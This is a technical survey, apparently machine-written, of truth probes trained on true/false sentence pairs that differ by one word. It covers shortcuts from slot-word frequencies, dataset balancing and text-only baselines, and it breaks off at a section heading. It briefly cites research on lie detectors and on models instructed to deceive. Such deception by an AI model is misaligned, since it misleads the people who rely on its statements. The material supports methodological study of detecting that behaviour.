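# Token-identity shortcuts in truth probes trained on true and false statements that differ by one word

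## How truth probes are built from pairs that differ by one word

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from the internal activity of a language model processing that statement. Researchers record this activity as numbers and fit the classifier to them, without changing the language model. They are interested in probes because a language model sometimes outputs a falsehood about something it gets right in other circumstances, and a reliable probe could expose such cases. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes for truth, lying or deception. They found that many strongly track something that merely correlates with truth in the training data, such as how likely a response is.

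Many truth probes are trained on one-word pairs of simple factual sentences. Each pair has a true and a false statement that are identical except for one substituted word, the slot word. For example, "The city of Paris is in France" is true and "The city of Paris is in Peru" is false, and the slot word is the country. This design keeps most irrelevant differences out of the data, but a probe can still learn which slot words tend to occur in true sentences and which in false ones.

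### From a sentence to a vector

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the usual notation, given in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a statement consists of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, and each of the $L$ layers that follow recomputes the vector at every position from the previous layer's output. The vector at token $i$ after layer $j$ is written $h_i^{(j)}$, and these vectors are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token sentence yields 320 such vectors after the embedding layer.

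In models of this type, the vector at each token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. In "The city of Paris is in France", the vector at "Paris" therefore cannot reflect "France". Most researchers record the vector at the last token, where the whole statement is available. The position of the recorded token, called the readout position, determines how directly the slot word's identity reaches the probe. Marks and Tegmark (2024), in *The Geometry of Truth*, read the full stop that ends each of their statements. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, did not specify a token, but Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, inspected the earlier paper's code and found that it uses the last one.

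Researchers also have to pick a layer to probe. Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers in the upper half of two 32-layer models. For every layer, Bao and colleagues divided the variance between the true and false groups by the variance within them, then chose the layer with the highest ratio.

### Fitting the probe

The recorded vectors, each with a label $y$ (1 for true, 0 for false), form an ordinary classification problem. The commonest probe is logistic regression. In the version that Poulis and colleagues use, the researcher subtracts the average training vector $\mu$ from each activation vector $x$ and computes

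$$p(\text{true} \mid x) = \sigma\big(w^{\top}(x-\mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight for each of the $d$ numbers. When the weighted sum is positive, the probability is above one half and the probe outputs "true". Fitting the probe means finding the $w$ that minimises the log loss, $-\sum_i \left[ y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \right]$, which is large when the probe assigns a low probability to the correct label. Researchers often call the fitted $w$ a truth direction.

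Marks and Tegmark proposed a simpler alternative that needs no search, the mass-mean probe. It takes the average vector of the true statements, $\mu^+$, and subtracts the average vector of the false ones, $\mu^-$:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(\text{true} \mid x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top}x),$$

again on centred data. For test statements that come from the same distribution as the training statements they use a corrected form, $\sigma(\theta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors after subtracting each group's own mean. The correction reduces the influence of directions in which the vectors vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to the label.

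The difference-of-means probe was motivated by a weakness of logistic regression. If the model encodes truth along one direction and an unrelated property along another, and the two directions are not at right angles, logistic regression tilts $w$ away from the truth direction to cancel the interference. The difference of means still points along the truth direction as long as the unrelated property is equally common in true and false statements, a condition that slot words can violate.

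Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network with three hidden layers as their truth probe, but linear probes have since become the norm. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares logistic regression, mass-mean probes and two other classifiers, using a random 80% of the statements for training and the rest for testing. A probe of any kind receives only vectors and labels, so any direction that separates the labels lowers the loss, whether the model encodes truth along it or something else that correlates with the label.

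### Making pairs from a table of facts

Azaria and Mitchell built most of their statements from tables. Their table of chemical elements has one row per element, with columns for properties such as atomic number, symbol and standard state (solid, liquid or gas). A template turns an element's name and one of its properties into a true sentence, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1" (in Servedio and colleagues' wording). To make a false sentence, the procedure picks another row at random and copies its value for that property into the same template, which might give "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". If the other row has the same value, the procedure draws again. The substituted value is usually a word or a number, but it is sometimes a whole phrase, such as another animal's "long, tubular snout" in a sentence about a whale.

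The resulting True-False dataset has 6,084 sentences on six topics. The sentences for five of the topics come from tables. For the sixth, scientific facts, Azaria and Mitchell asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites, and two people checked the results. Azaria and Mitchell needed topics with little in common because they trained on five and tested on the remaining one.

Marks and Tegmark wanted simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous statements. They used a single template for each dataset. For their *cities* set, they listed cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, excluding city-states and cities that share a name, and wrote one true and one false sentence about each. The set has 1,496 sentences, or 748 pairs.

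| Dataset | Template or example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| True-False: cities | "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" | 1,458 |
| True-False: inventions | "Grace Hopper invented the COBOL programming language" | 876 |
| True-False: chemical elements | "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" | 930 |
| True-False: animals | "The llama has a diet of herbivore" | 1,008 |
| True-False: companies | "Meta Platforms has headquarters in United States" | 1,200 |
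| True-False: scientific facts | "Ice sinks in water due to its higher density" (false) | 612 |
| Curated: *cities* | "The city of [city] is in [country]." | 1,496 |
| Curated: *sp_en_trans* | "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'." | 354 |
| Curated: *larger_than*, *smaller_than* | "x is larger than y." / "x is smaller than y." | 1,980 each |
| Curated: *neg_cities*, *neg_sp_en_trans* | the same sentences with "not" | 1,496 and 354 |
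| Curated: conjunctions and disjunctions of *cities* | two city statements joined by "and" or "or" | 1,500 each |

In the Spanish set, half of the words are matched with their correct translation and the other half with a random English word from the same list. Marks then deleted ambiguous cases by hand. These statements are not strictly pairs, but they still share a fixed template with a slot, so the same questions about slot words arise. Marks and Tegmark also tested their probes on less tidy collections. The largest has 31,960 statements adapted from CounterFact, a set of factual sentences that come with false substitutes.

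Both families date from 2023, and researchers still use them, so a flaw in the original sentences affects a good deal of later work. In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler combined *cities* and *sp_en_trans* with four topics from the True-False dataset and added negated versions. Three 2025 papers reused that collection: *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* to study models with some weights removed, *Quantized but Deceptive?* to study models with numbers rounded to save memory, and *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* to study models instructed to deceive. Bao and colleagues also used it. In 2026 Poulis and colleagues built their factual tasks on *cities*, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* followed Marks and Tegmark's training protocol.

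### Why researchers swap a single word

If true and false sentences differed in topic or length, a probe could use that difference to separate them. One-word pairs rule this out, because the two sentences in a pair share the subject, the template and (nearly always) the number of words. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) gives the pair "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and argues that subtracting one sentence's vector from the other's cancels what the two have in common.

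The mass-mean formula makes the cancellation explicit. With $N$ pairs, the difference between the two group averages equals the average difference within pairs:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i^{\text{true}} - x_i^{\text{false}}\right).$$

Anything the Paris sentences contribute equally to both vectors cancels out in the sum. This design is meant to prevent a problem that appears in less closely matched data. The company statements in the True-False dataset, for example, follow three templates. On the web page for their paper, Marks and Tegmark report that the two directions in which the model's vectors vary most mainly separate those templates from one another, rather than true statements from false ones.

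Inserting "not" would also make a true sentence false. Vicidomini rejects this method for the basic pairs because the added word shifts the position of everything after it, and because models encode whether a sentence is affirmative or negated along its own direction, which would become entangled with truth. Changing a content word avoids both problems, but it leaves the two sentences with different content words.

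### The token-identity shortcut

The slot word, the word that differs between the two statements in a pair, can appear more often in a dataset's true statements than in its false ones. A probe that uses the token-identity shortcut predicts the truth label from the slot word alone, regardless of whether the word fits the rest of the sentence. It would score "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Lima is in France" alike, because the slot word in both is "France".

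The standard state of the elements is an extreme case. Most elements are solid, so most true sentences about standard state contain "solid". The procedure redraws until the value differs, so a false sentence about a solid element must contain "liquid" or "gas". A rule that labels every "solid" sentence true and every other sentence false is therefore right about both members of the pair for every solid element, without using any knowledge of chemistry. Servedio and colleagues list the small number of possible values for such properties as a limitation of the dataset. Arithmetic gives *larger_than* a similar feature. Its 1,980 statements match the number of ordered pairs of its 45 number words, which run from fifty-one to ninety-nine without the multiples of ten. Every statement ending in "larger than fifty-one" is true and every statement ending in "larger than ninety-nine" false.

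The mass-mean formula also shows how frequencies get into a probe. Imagine vectors that encode the slot word $w$ and nothing else, so that each statement has the vector $e(w)$. Write $f_T(w)$ for the share of true statements that contain $w$ and $f_F(w)$ for the share of false ones. Then

$$\theta = \sum_w \left[f_T(w) - f_F(w)\right] e(w).$$

If every slot word appears equally often in true and false statements, the sum is zero and the probe cannot predict labels. Any imbalance gives it a direction that predicts labels, even though these imaginary vectors contain no information about truth. Only frequencies within the dataset matter, so how common a word is in English does not affect $\theta$ as long as the dataset uses it equally often in true and false statements.

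Marks and Tegmark drew each false country in *cities* with a probability equal to its frequency among the true statements, so that sentences ending in "China" would not be disproportionately true. Choosing a row at random in the True-False dataset has a similar effect, because a common value occupies many rows. The balance is only approximate in both datasets. Some words appear more often in true or in false statements by chance, and China can never be the false country for a Chinese city, so the most frequent countries appear somewhat less often in false statements than in true ones.

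Word counts like these can show that a dataset permits the shortcut, but not that a particular probe uses it, since real activations may also carry a better signal and the fitted direction may draw on either or both. The counts do change what a high score means. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) revisits Marks and Tegmark's data with this concern and argues that a raw probe score has no fixed meaning until we know how well the input text alone predicts the answer.

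### Two rival explanations: probability and association

A probe can also track the probability the model assigns to a sentence instead of its truth. A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the log probability of a sentence is the sum of the logs of these probabilities. When the two sentences in a pair differ only in their last word, all the earlier terms are equal, so the more probable sentence is the one with the likelier last word, such as "France" rather than "Peru" after "The city of Paris is in". The likelier word is usually the true one. Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log probability from LLaMA-2-70B on *cities*, and 0.95 on *sp_en_trans*. Negation reverses the relation. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still ranks "France" first among countries, which makes the sentence false, and the correlation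 on *neg_cities* is −0.63. Von Klinski and colleagues reversed the relation by adding wrongly answered example questions to the context, along with a scoring rule that favours false answers, which made the model more likely to answer the next question falsely.

Words such as "Beijing" and "China" are associated regardless of the claim being made about them, and Marks and Tegmark suggest that models may encode this association along a separate direction. Association differs from probability because it depends only on the two words, while the probability of a sentence also depends on its length and the rest of its wording. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7b gives "The Earth is flat" a probability more than a thousand times that of "The Earth is flat like a pancake", although the association between "Earth" and "flat" is presumably the same in both.

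Probability and association both depend on the combination of subject and slot word. Replacing "Paris" with "Lima" in "The city of Paris is in France" sharply lowers both, but a probe that uses only the slot word gives the same output because the slot word is still "France". The negated statements in *neg_cities* contain the same cities and countries as *cities* with every label reversed, so a probe that tracks probability, association or slot-word frequency will tend to predict the opposite of the correct labels. Such a failure counts against the claim that the probe tracks truth, but does not show which of the three it tracks.

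## How much accuracy word frequencies alone can give

Researchers can calculate the highest accuracy a probe could get from the slot word alone by counting how often each slot word appears in true and in false statements, without running a language model. This maximum depends heavily on how they chose the false values.

### The best rule for a single word

Take a dataset with equal numbers of true and false statements. Let $p(w)$ be the share of true statements whose slot word is $w$, and $q(w)$ the share of false ones (the same frequencies as $f_T$ and $f_F$ in the mass-mean formula). A classifier that sees only the slot word has to give the same answer every time $w$ appears, so it does best to output whichever label $w$ has more often. True statements with $w$ make up $p(w)/2$ of the dataset and false ones $q(w)/2$. The best accuracy is therefore

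$$A=\sum_w \tfrac12\max\big(p(w),\,q(w)\big)=\frac12+\frac14\sum_w\big|p(w)-q(w)\big|.$$

The second form follows because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference, and $p$ and $q$ each add up to 1. $A$ ranges from 50%, when every word is equally common in true and false statements, to 100%, when no word occurs in both.

Suppose a dataset covers 100 cities, of which 50 are in China, 30 in India, 10 in Peru and 10 in Chad. Each city gets one true sentence and one false sentence, whose country is drawn at random from the other three. "China" can appear in a false sentence only for the 50 cities outside China, each with probability 1/3, so on average about 16.7 false sentences contain it. The same calculation gives 23.3 for India and 30 each for Peru and Chad. The absolute differences between $p$ and $q$ are 0.333, 0.067, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8, so $A =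 0.5 + 0.8/4 = 70\%$. A rule that ignores the city and outputs "true" for China and India and "false" for Peru and Chad achieves this accuracy. It correctly classifies 80 of the 100 true sentences and, on average, 60 of the 100 false ones.

Many probe papers report AUROC instead of accuracy. To compute AUROC, researchers compare every true statement in the dataset with every false one and take the share of comparisons in which the true statement has the higher score, counting ties as half. Chance is 0.5, and scoring each country by $p(w)/q(w)$ in this example gives 0.73.

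### When balancing works and when it cannot

The researcher can remove the shortcut in this example by choosing the false countries differently. The 50 cities outside China all get "China" as their false country, and the 50 Chinese cities get "India" 30 times, "Peru" 10 times and "Chad" 10 times. Each country then appears equally often in true and false statements, so the slot word alone gives 50% accuracy.

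This only just works, because China has exactly half of the cities. Suppose one value $v$ is correct for a share $m > 1/2$ of the subjects, and each subject has one true and one false statement. Then $p(v) = m$. A false statement can contain $v$ only if its subject is one of the remaining $1-m$, so $q(v) \le 1-m$. The rule "true if the slot word is $v$, otherwise false" has accuracy

$$\tfrac12\,p(v)+\tfrac12\,\big(1-q(v)\big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,m+\tfrac12\,m\;=\;m.$$

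So the slot word alone gives an accuracy of at least $m$, however the researcher chooses the false values. If 70 of the 100 cities were Chinese, this minimum would be 70%. The researcher could lower it only by dropping some of the Chinese cities or by no longer having one true and one false statement per city.

If no value is correct for more than half of the subjects, the false statements can always be chosen so that each value occurs in them exactly as often as in the true ones. Suppose the subjects are listed in groups that share a correct value, and the largest group has $M$ subjects. Each subject's false statement uses the correct value of the subject $M$ places later, wrapping around at the end of the list. This shift uses each value as often as before, and no subject gets its own value because subjects in the same group are at most $M - 1$ places apart.

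In practice, a relation can have too few usable false values. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built 1,151,844 true and false statements from a public database of facts, taking each false value from another subject of the same relation. They dropped one relation because they could place false values for only 758 of its 1,657 subjects. One possible cause is that most of the subjects shared the same value. If each value can appear in false statements only as often as in true ones, a value that is correct for 77% of subjects leaves false values for only 46% of them, about the proportion here.

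### What a linear classifier learns from balanced words

The formula for $A$ describes the best possible rule, while probes and text classifiers usually minimise log loss. Consider logistic regression on the words of a statement, with a feature $x_w$ that is 1 if word $w$ is present and 0 otherwise, a weight $\beta_w$ for each word and a constant term. Half of the labels $y$ are 1. At zero weights and zero constant the predicted probability is 1/2 for every statement, and the slope of the expected log loss with respect to $\beta_w$ is

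$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tfrac12-y)\,x_w\big]=-\operatorname{Cov}(x_w,\,y).$$

If no word correlates with the label, all these slopes and the slope for the constant are zero. Log loss is convex in the weights, so a point with zero slope in every direction is a global minimum. In the population, the best logistic regression can do is use zero weights and predict 1/2 for every statement. Adding a penalty on large weights doesn't change this. If the words are unbalanced, the best weights are no longer zero. In the four-country example with random false countries, a classifier that sees only the slot word gives each country a score of $\log(p/q)$, which is 1.10 for China, 0.25 for India and −1.10 for Peru and Chad.

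The same reasoning covers activation vectors. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that three conditions are equivalent: the features have zero covariance with the label, the classes have the same average vector, and no linear predictor beats a constant one under any convex loss. One direction follows because, for a convex loss, replacing every vector in a class with the class average never raises a linear predictor's expected loss. If the averages are equal, every input becomes the same vector, so the predictor can do no better than a constant one. Vectors that encode only the slot word have equal class averages whenever $p$ and $q$ are identical, so balancing disables logistic regression as well as the mass-mean probe.

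*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even when true and false statements have equal averages, a nonlinear classifier may still predict the label, and that some linear scores can still rank true above false, because AUROC depends on order and not on averages. Suppose a third of the true statements score −2, the rest score 1, and every false statement scores 0. Both averages are 0, but the AUROC is 0.67. This can happen with activations because they also reflect the subject and how well it fits the slot word, but not with the slot word alone, since identical frequencies leave no information for any classifier to use.

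### How the published datasets choose false values

For *cities*, Marks and Tegmark drew false countries in proportion to their frequency among the true statements. If the correct country could come up too, this would match $p$ and $q$ on average, but some of the "false" sentences would then be true. Excluding it changes the frequencies to

$$q(w)=p(w)\sum_{v\neq w}\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the correct countries of the cities that could receive $w$. In the four-country example this puts "China" in 32.5 false sentences instead of 50, and the slot word alone gives 58.7%.

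| How false countries are chosen | China | India | Peru | Chad | Slot word alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (true sentences, for comparison) | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 | |
| Each of the other three equally likely | 16.7 | 23.3 | 30 | 30 | 70% |
| In proportion to frequency, correct country excluded | 32.5 | 36.7 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 58.7% |
| Counts matched exactly | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The example exaggerates the problem, because real lists contain more countries and the largest has a smaller share. If one country has a share $m$ of the cities and the rest are spread thinly over many others, sampling in proportion to frequency gives $q = m(1-m)$ for that country and an accuracy of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 m^2$. With $m = 0.2$ this is 52%, compared with about 60% if the country in each false statement were drawn uniformly from the others. The rule in *cities* therefore removes most of the shortcut,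 and what remains depends mainly on the largest country's share. Exact matching would have removed the rest, provided that no country had more than half of the cities.

Azaria and Mitchell's method of copying the value from a random row gives the same formula. Other descriptions are harder to match to a formula. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) pairs each of about 1,200 known facts with a false value from the pool of values that occur with the same relation, excluding the fact's own. The accuracy available from the slot word depends on whether a value that is correct for many subjects appears in the pool many times or once. The procedure then keeps a pair only if the model classifies both statements correctly. This filter can upset any balance the sampling achieved between a word's true and false uses, so the accuracy depends on the word counts in the final dataset.

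*larger_than* includes all ordered pairs of the 45 number words. A number larger than $r$ of the others comes last in $r$ false statements and $44-r$ true ones. The best rule using only the last number labels a statement "true" if that number is in the lower half and "false" if it is in the upper half, which is right 75.6% of the time. A linear classifier with separate weights for the first and last number can reach 100% by giving larger numbers higher weights in first position and lower weights in last position. A classifier that ignores word order is right half the time, because "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and its reverse contain the same words but have opposite labels.

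These figures depend on assumptions about how the data arose. Garg instead trained text-only classifiers on several of Marks and Tegmark's datasets and measured their accuracy.

### Few possible values and many

Servedio and colleagues argue that a property with few possible values, such as an element's standard state, is easier to evaluate than one with many, such as a city's country. False statements about a property with few values can be easy to classify, they argue.

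A small number of values is not enough to create the token-identity shortcut. If solids, liquids and gases were equally common, and each false sentence used one of the two wrong states at random, each state would appear in a third of the false sentences and the slot word would give 50% accuracy. But with only a few values, it is more likely that one of them is correct for most subjects, and then the balancing limit applies. If 90 of 100 elements are solid, the word alone gives at least 90% on sentences about standard state. If those sentences make up a fifth of a mixed dataset, and all the others have balanced slot words of their own, the overall figure is 58%, so an unremarkable average does not rule out a template where the shortcut works almost perfectly.

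Azaria and Mitchell test each probe on a topic left out of its training data, which limits how much word frequencies can raise its accuracy. A probe tested on elements was trained on no sentences about elements, so it had little chance to learn that "solid" usually goes with true. A probe trained and tested on elements could learn this.

To make the false statements more plausible, Servedio and colleagues replaced the random draw with one guided by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text. They kept a fact only if the model ranked the true value among the most plausible 10% of candidates. They then drew the false value from candidates whose perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true sentence, favouring the more plausible ones. Standard state has only three candidates, and 10% of three is less than one, so facts about it can pass only if the threshold rounds up.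 The number of element statements fell from 930 to 118 for Llama 2-7b and to 220 for OPT-6.7b.

This procedure targets plausibility, but it may create a new imbalance between words. Servedio and colleagues found that models consistently give lower perplexity to certain values whatever the subject. Those values would tend to appear in a larger share of the false statements than of the true ones, and a probe could then learn to treat them as signs of falsehood.

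### Small samples

A long list of values makes exact balance easier, but it also leaves fewer occurrences of each word, and chance alone then produces imbalances. Suppose each of $n$ occurrences of a word is equally likely to be true or false, independently of the others. If every slot word occurs $n$ times, the formula applied to the observed counts gives on average about

$$A\approx\frac12+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}.$$

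If each word is equally likely to appear in true and false statements, guessing the label that each word has more often in a sample gives an accuracy on that sample of roughly 62% for 10 occurrences per word and 54% for 100. The gain over 50% would not carry over to new statements produced in the same way, because a word's chance surplus of one label in one sample doesn't predict its surplus in the next.

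The Spanish set *sp_en_trans*, with 354 statements, is an extreme case. If the translations are all different, each English word occurs in at most one true statement and an average of 0.5 false ones. A rule that memorised the more common label of each word would be right about 80% of the time on these same statements. Neither that figure nor a probe's accuracy on its own training statements is evidence of more than memorisation, so both the rule and the probe need to be tested on held-out data. How the data are split also matters. If each word's true and false totals are exactly equal, a word that occurs in more true than false statements in the training part must occur in more false than true statements in the test part, which can push a word classifier below 50%.

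Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a test for telling real imbalances from chance ones. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label. For two labels this means $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every feature $x_i$. If a word occurs $n$ times and a share $\hat p$ of its statements have a given label, the test statistic is

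$$z=\frac{\hat p-0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}.$$

The threshold for $z$ rises with the number of words tested, to limit false alarms. For 50 slot words and an overall error rate of 1%, it is about 3.5. For a word that occurs 25 times to reach this threshold, at least 85% of its statements would have to be true, compared with only 53.5% for a word that occurs 2,500 times. A small dataset can therefore pass the test and still have a substantial bias. Gardner and colleagues also found that models respond to moderate imbalances. They used a model trained on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one follows from the other, and gave it inputs containing a single word. The words most strongly associated with "follows" in the test raised the predicted probability of that label by 14.7 percentage points compared with the least associated words. Because this model was a fully trained classifier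 rather than a probe on fixed activations, the result does not show how strongly a truth probe would respond.

### When small edits remove the correlation

Gardner and colleagues analysed when small edits, such as changing one word to make a true statement false, remove correlations between words and labels. They model the original bias as rejection. A data collector draws examples from a balanced source but, whenever word $i$ appears with the label "false", discards the example with probability $r_i$ and draws another. The share of true examples among those containing the word is then $1/(2-r_i)$, which rises from one half to 1 as $r_i$ grows from 0 to 1.

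The redraw in one-word pairs works much like this, but it results from the requirement that false statements be false, not from human prejudice. When the procedure draws "China" for the false statement about a Chinese city, it has to reject the draw and try again. Suppose countries are sampled in proportion to their frequency, China has a share $m$ of the cities, and all other countries are rare. Then the procedure rejects a draw for a Chinese city with probability $m$, and a share $1/(2-m)$ of the "China" sentences is true.

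Gardner and colleagues define $s_i$ as the probability that an edit changed the label and $e_i$ as the probability that it inserted word $i$, both among edited texts that contain the word. Under strong independence assumptions, they prove that the word is uninformative in the edited texts if and only if the original data had no bias ($r_i = 0$), the edits change the label half of the time ($s_i = 1/2$), or the edits inserted every occurrence of the word ($e_i = 1$). They consider only the second condition practical for ordinary language data, and they treat the result as a guideline because human edits do not satisfy the assumptions.

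Two existing sets of edited texts fit the guideline. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, the median word had an edit sensitivity $s_i$ of 0.43. Many words in the original questions were associated with "yes", but in the edited questions almost all of these associations fell within the range expected by chance. For IMDb film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews showed no visible improvement over the originals.

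One-word pairs also reverse the label every time. The inserted slot word is always new, which seems to satisfy the condition $e_i = 1$, yet the edited statements are all false, so every word in them predicts "false" perfectly. The theorem does not apply because its proof requires that texts without the word start out half true and half false, and here all the originals are true. Only combining originals and edits can balance a word between true and false statements. Words that the edit leaves unchanged are then exactly balanced, as with "Paris", which occurs in one true and one false sentence. Whether the slot word is balanced depends on how the researcher chose the false values.

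### Objections to balancing every word

Gardner and colleagues claim more broadly that in language understanding tasks, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that such correlations arise in all but very rare circumstances, even without biased annotators. In his toy grammar for reviews such as "the pizza was delicious", some word predicts the sentiment unless negated wordings make up exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. He also shows that a word can be uninformative on its own and still affect the label. Balanced one-word pairs have this property. When "China" appears equally often in true and false sentences, it doesn't predict truth on its own, but replacing it with another country can reverse a sentence's truth value. Balancing the counts therefore doesn't stop a probe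 from using the slot word together with the city, which it must do to track truth.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words leaves shortcuts based on combinations of words. In their toy training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word is equally common under both labels, but a model can memorise the four phrases and then fail on "not very good". Balancing the combinations as well would eventually leave nothing to learn. For simple facts this would happen early, because balancing the pair "Paris" and "France" would mean labelling the same sentence both true and false.

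Some combinations still allow a probe to succeed without factual knowledge. In Wu and Wei's dataset, a spelling cue remains in two of the test relations. One pairs people with their given names, so a true sentence may match "Genichi" with "Gen'ichi". A text classifier given one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on this relation, which Wu and Wei kept in the test set.

The exactly balanced version of the four-country example has a similar gap. Every false sentence about a city outside China contains "China", so "Lima is in India" never occurs. A probe could label every sentence correctly by checking whether the city is Chinese and whether the slot word is "China", and outputting "true" when the two answers agree. This rule requires no information about which cities are in India, Peru or Chad. More varied false countries would make the rule fail, but because half of the cities are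 in China, any variation for the other half makes the word counts unbalanced again.

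## What classifiers that see only the words achieve

Word counts give the accuracy of the best possible rule based on the slot word alone. They do not show how much of that accuracy a classifier can learn from a limited number of statements, or whether other words in the sentence help. To find out, researchers train an ordinary text classifier on the same statements and labels as the probe, without using a language model. They use the accuracy of this text-only baseline on held-out statements as the floor for judging the probe's accuracy.

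### Building the baseline

The usual baseline counts pieces of text and fits a linear classifier to the counts:

1. List every word, every pair of adjacent words and every sequence of two to four characters in the probe's own training statements. These are the terms.
2. Count how often each term occurs in each statement.
3. Weight the counts by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives rarer terms more weight.
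4. Fit a logistic regression to the weighted counts and the truth labels.
5. Score the fitted classifier on the probe's own test statements, ignoring any term that did not occur in training.

The TF-IDF value of term $t$ in statement $s$ is

$$x_t(s)=\mathrm{tf}(t,s)\,\ln\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(t)},$$

where $\mathrm{tf}(t,s)$ is the number of times the term occurs in the statement, $N$ is the number of training statements and $\mathrm{df}(t)$ is the number of them that contain the term. In 1,000 training statements about cities, the word "city" occurs in all of them and gets a value of 0. "France" gets 3.9 if it occurs in 20 statements, and "Paris" gets 6.2 if it occurs in two. Software packages often add small constants to the formula. The weighting does not limit what a linear classifier can express, because the classifier can undo each factor in its own weights. It matters when the fit penalises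 large weights, since a rare term then needs only a small weight to have an effect.

Single words can capture the token-identity shortcut, word pairs record some of the word order, and character sequences let the classifier use parts of words, such as the "stan" at the end of several country names. A city that appears only in the test set can still share character sequences with cities in the training set.

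A simple text classifier has advantages over more powerful ones here. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of fake and real news, gives three reasons for choosing TF-IDF with a linear classifier. Each term has a single weight that a researcher can inspect, the results are exactly reproducible, and the classifier is incapable of sophisticated inference, so that cannot explain a high score.

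Researchers also have to choose which baseline a probe must beat. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares its probes with a baseline that always guesses the most common label, a TF-IDF classifier on words and word pairs, and classifiers on features such as text length, capitalised words and digits. It treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if the probe beats the strongest of these baselines, and it reports the difference in percentage points.

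### Floors for Marks and Tegmark's datasets

Garg built text-only baselines from all three types of term for eleven of the datasets that Marks and Tegmark used. Besides the linear classifier, Garg tried a small neural network and two versions of gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. These nonlinear classifiers used TF-IDF values compressed to 1,024 numbers per statement. For each dataset, Garg chose the classifier that did best on a validation portion of the training statements and scored it once on the test statements.

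| Dataset | Floor | 95% interval | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cities* | 0.46 | 0.40–0.52 | 0.46 |
| *neg_cities* | 0.45 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.45 |
| *sp_en_trans* | 0.65 | 0.52–0.76 | 0.65 |
| *neg_sp_en_trans* | 0.49 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.56 |
| *larger_than* | 0.99 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.99 |
| *smaller_than* | 0.97 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.97 |
| Conjunctions of *cities* | 0.56 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.54 |
| Disjunctions of *cities* | 0.53 | 0.48–0.59 | 0.53 |
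| Companies (from the True-False dataset) | 0.53 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.43 |
| CommonClaim | 0.62 | 0.59–0.65 | 0.62 |
| CounterFact | 0.53 | 0.52–0.54 | 0.50 |

Chance is 0.50, or 0.51 for the two Spanish sets. In *neg_sp_en_trans*, the linear classifier did better on the test statements than the classifier Garg had selected. Choosing the higher score after seeing the test results would bias the floor upwards, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one.

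Under Marks and Tegmark's sampling rule, the slot word gives a classifier a small advantage on *cities*, with accuracy of about 52% if the largest country has a fifth of the cities. The result is consistent with this, but its interval of six points either side is too wide to distinguish 52% from 50%.

A random split may also push the floor for *cities* below 50%, as it can whenever words are exactly balanced between true and false statements. Each city occurs in one true and one false statement, so if only one of them is in the training data, any weight the classifier learns for the city favors the wrong label for the other. This could hide a small cue from the country names. A pair-grouped split avoids the problem by keeping both statements in the same part of the split.

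The 0.65 for *sp_en_trans* is uncertain because the test set has only about 71 statements, a fifth of the 354. The score means about 46 correct answers instead of the 36 expected by chance. Memorised translations are an unlikely cause, because if every Spanish word has a different English translation, an English word from a true training statement can occur only in false test statements.

The floor for CounterFact is much lower, and the estimate is more reliable because the dataset is far larger. The linear classifier scores 0.50 and boosted trees score 0.53. The difference may arise because trees can use combinations of terms, such as a particular answer in a particular template, while the linear classifier only adds up separate term scores.

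CommonClaim contains statements that a language model generated and people labelled, rather than pairs that differ by one word, so its true and false statements can differ in style as well as content. One false example that Marks and Tegmark quote begins "Contrary to popular belief".

### Why wording is enough for number comparisons

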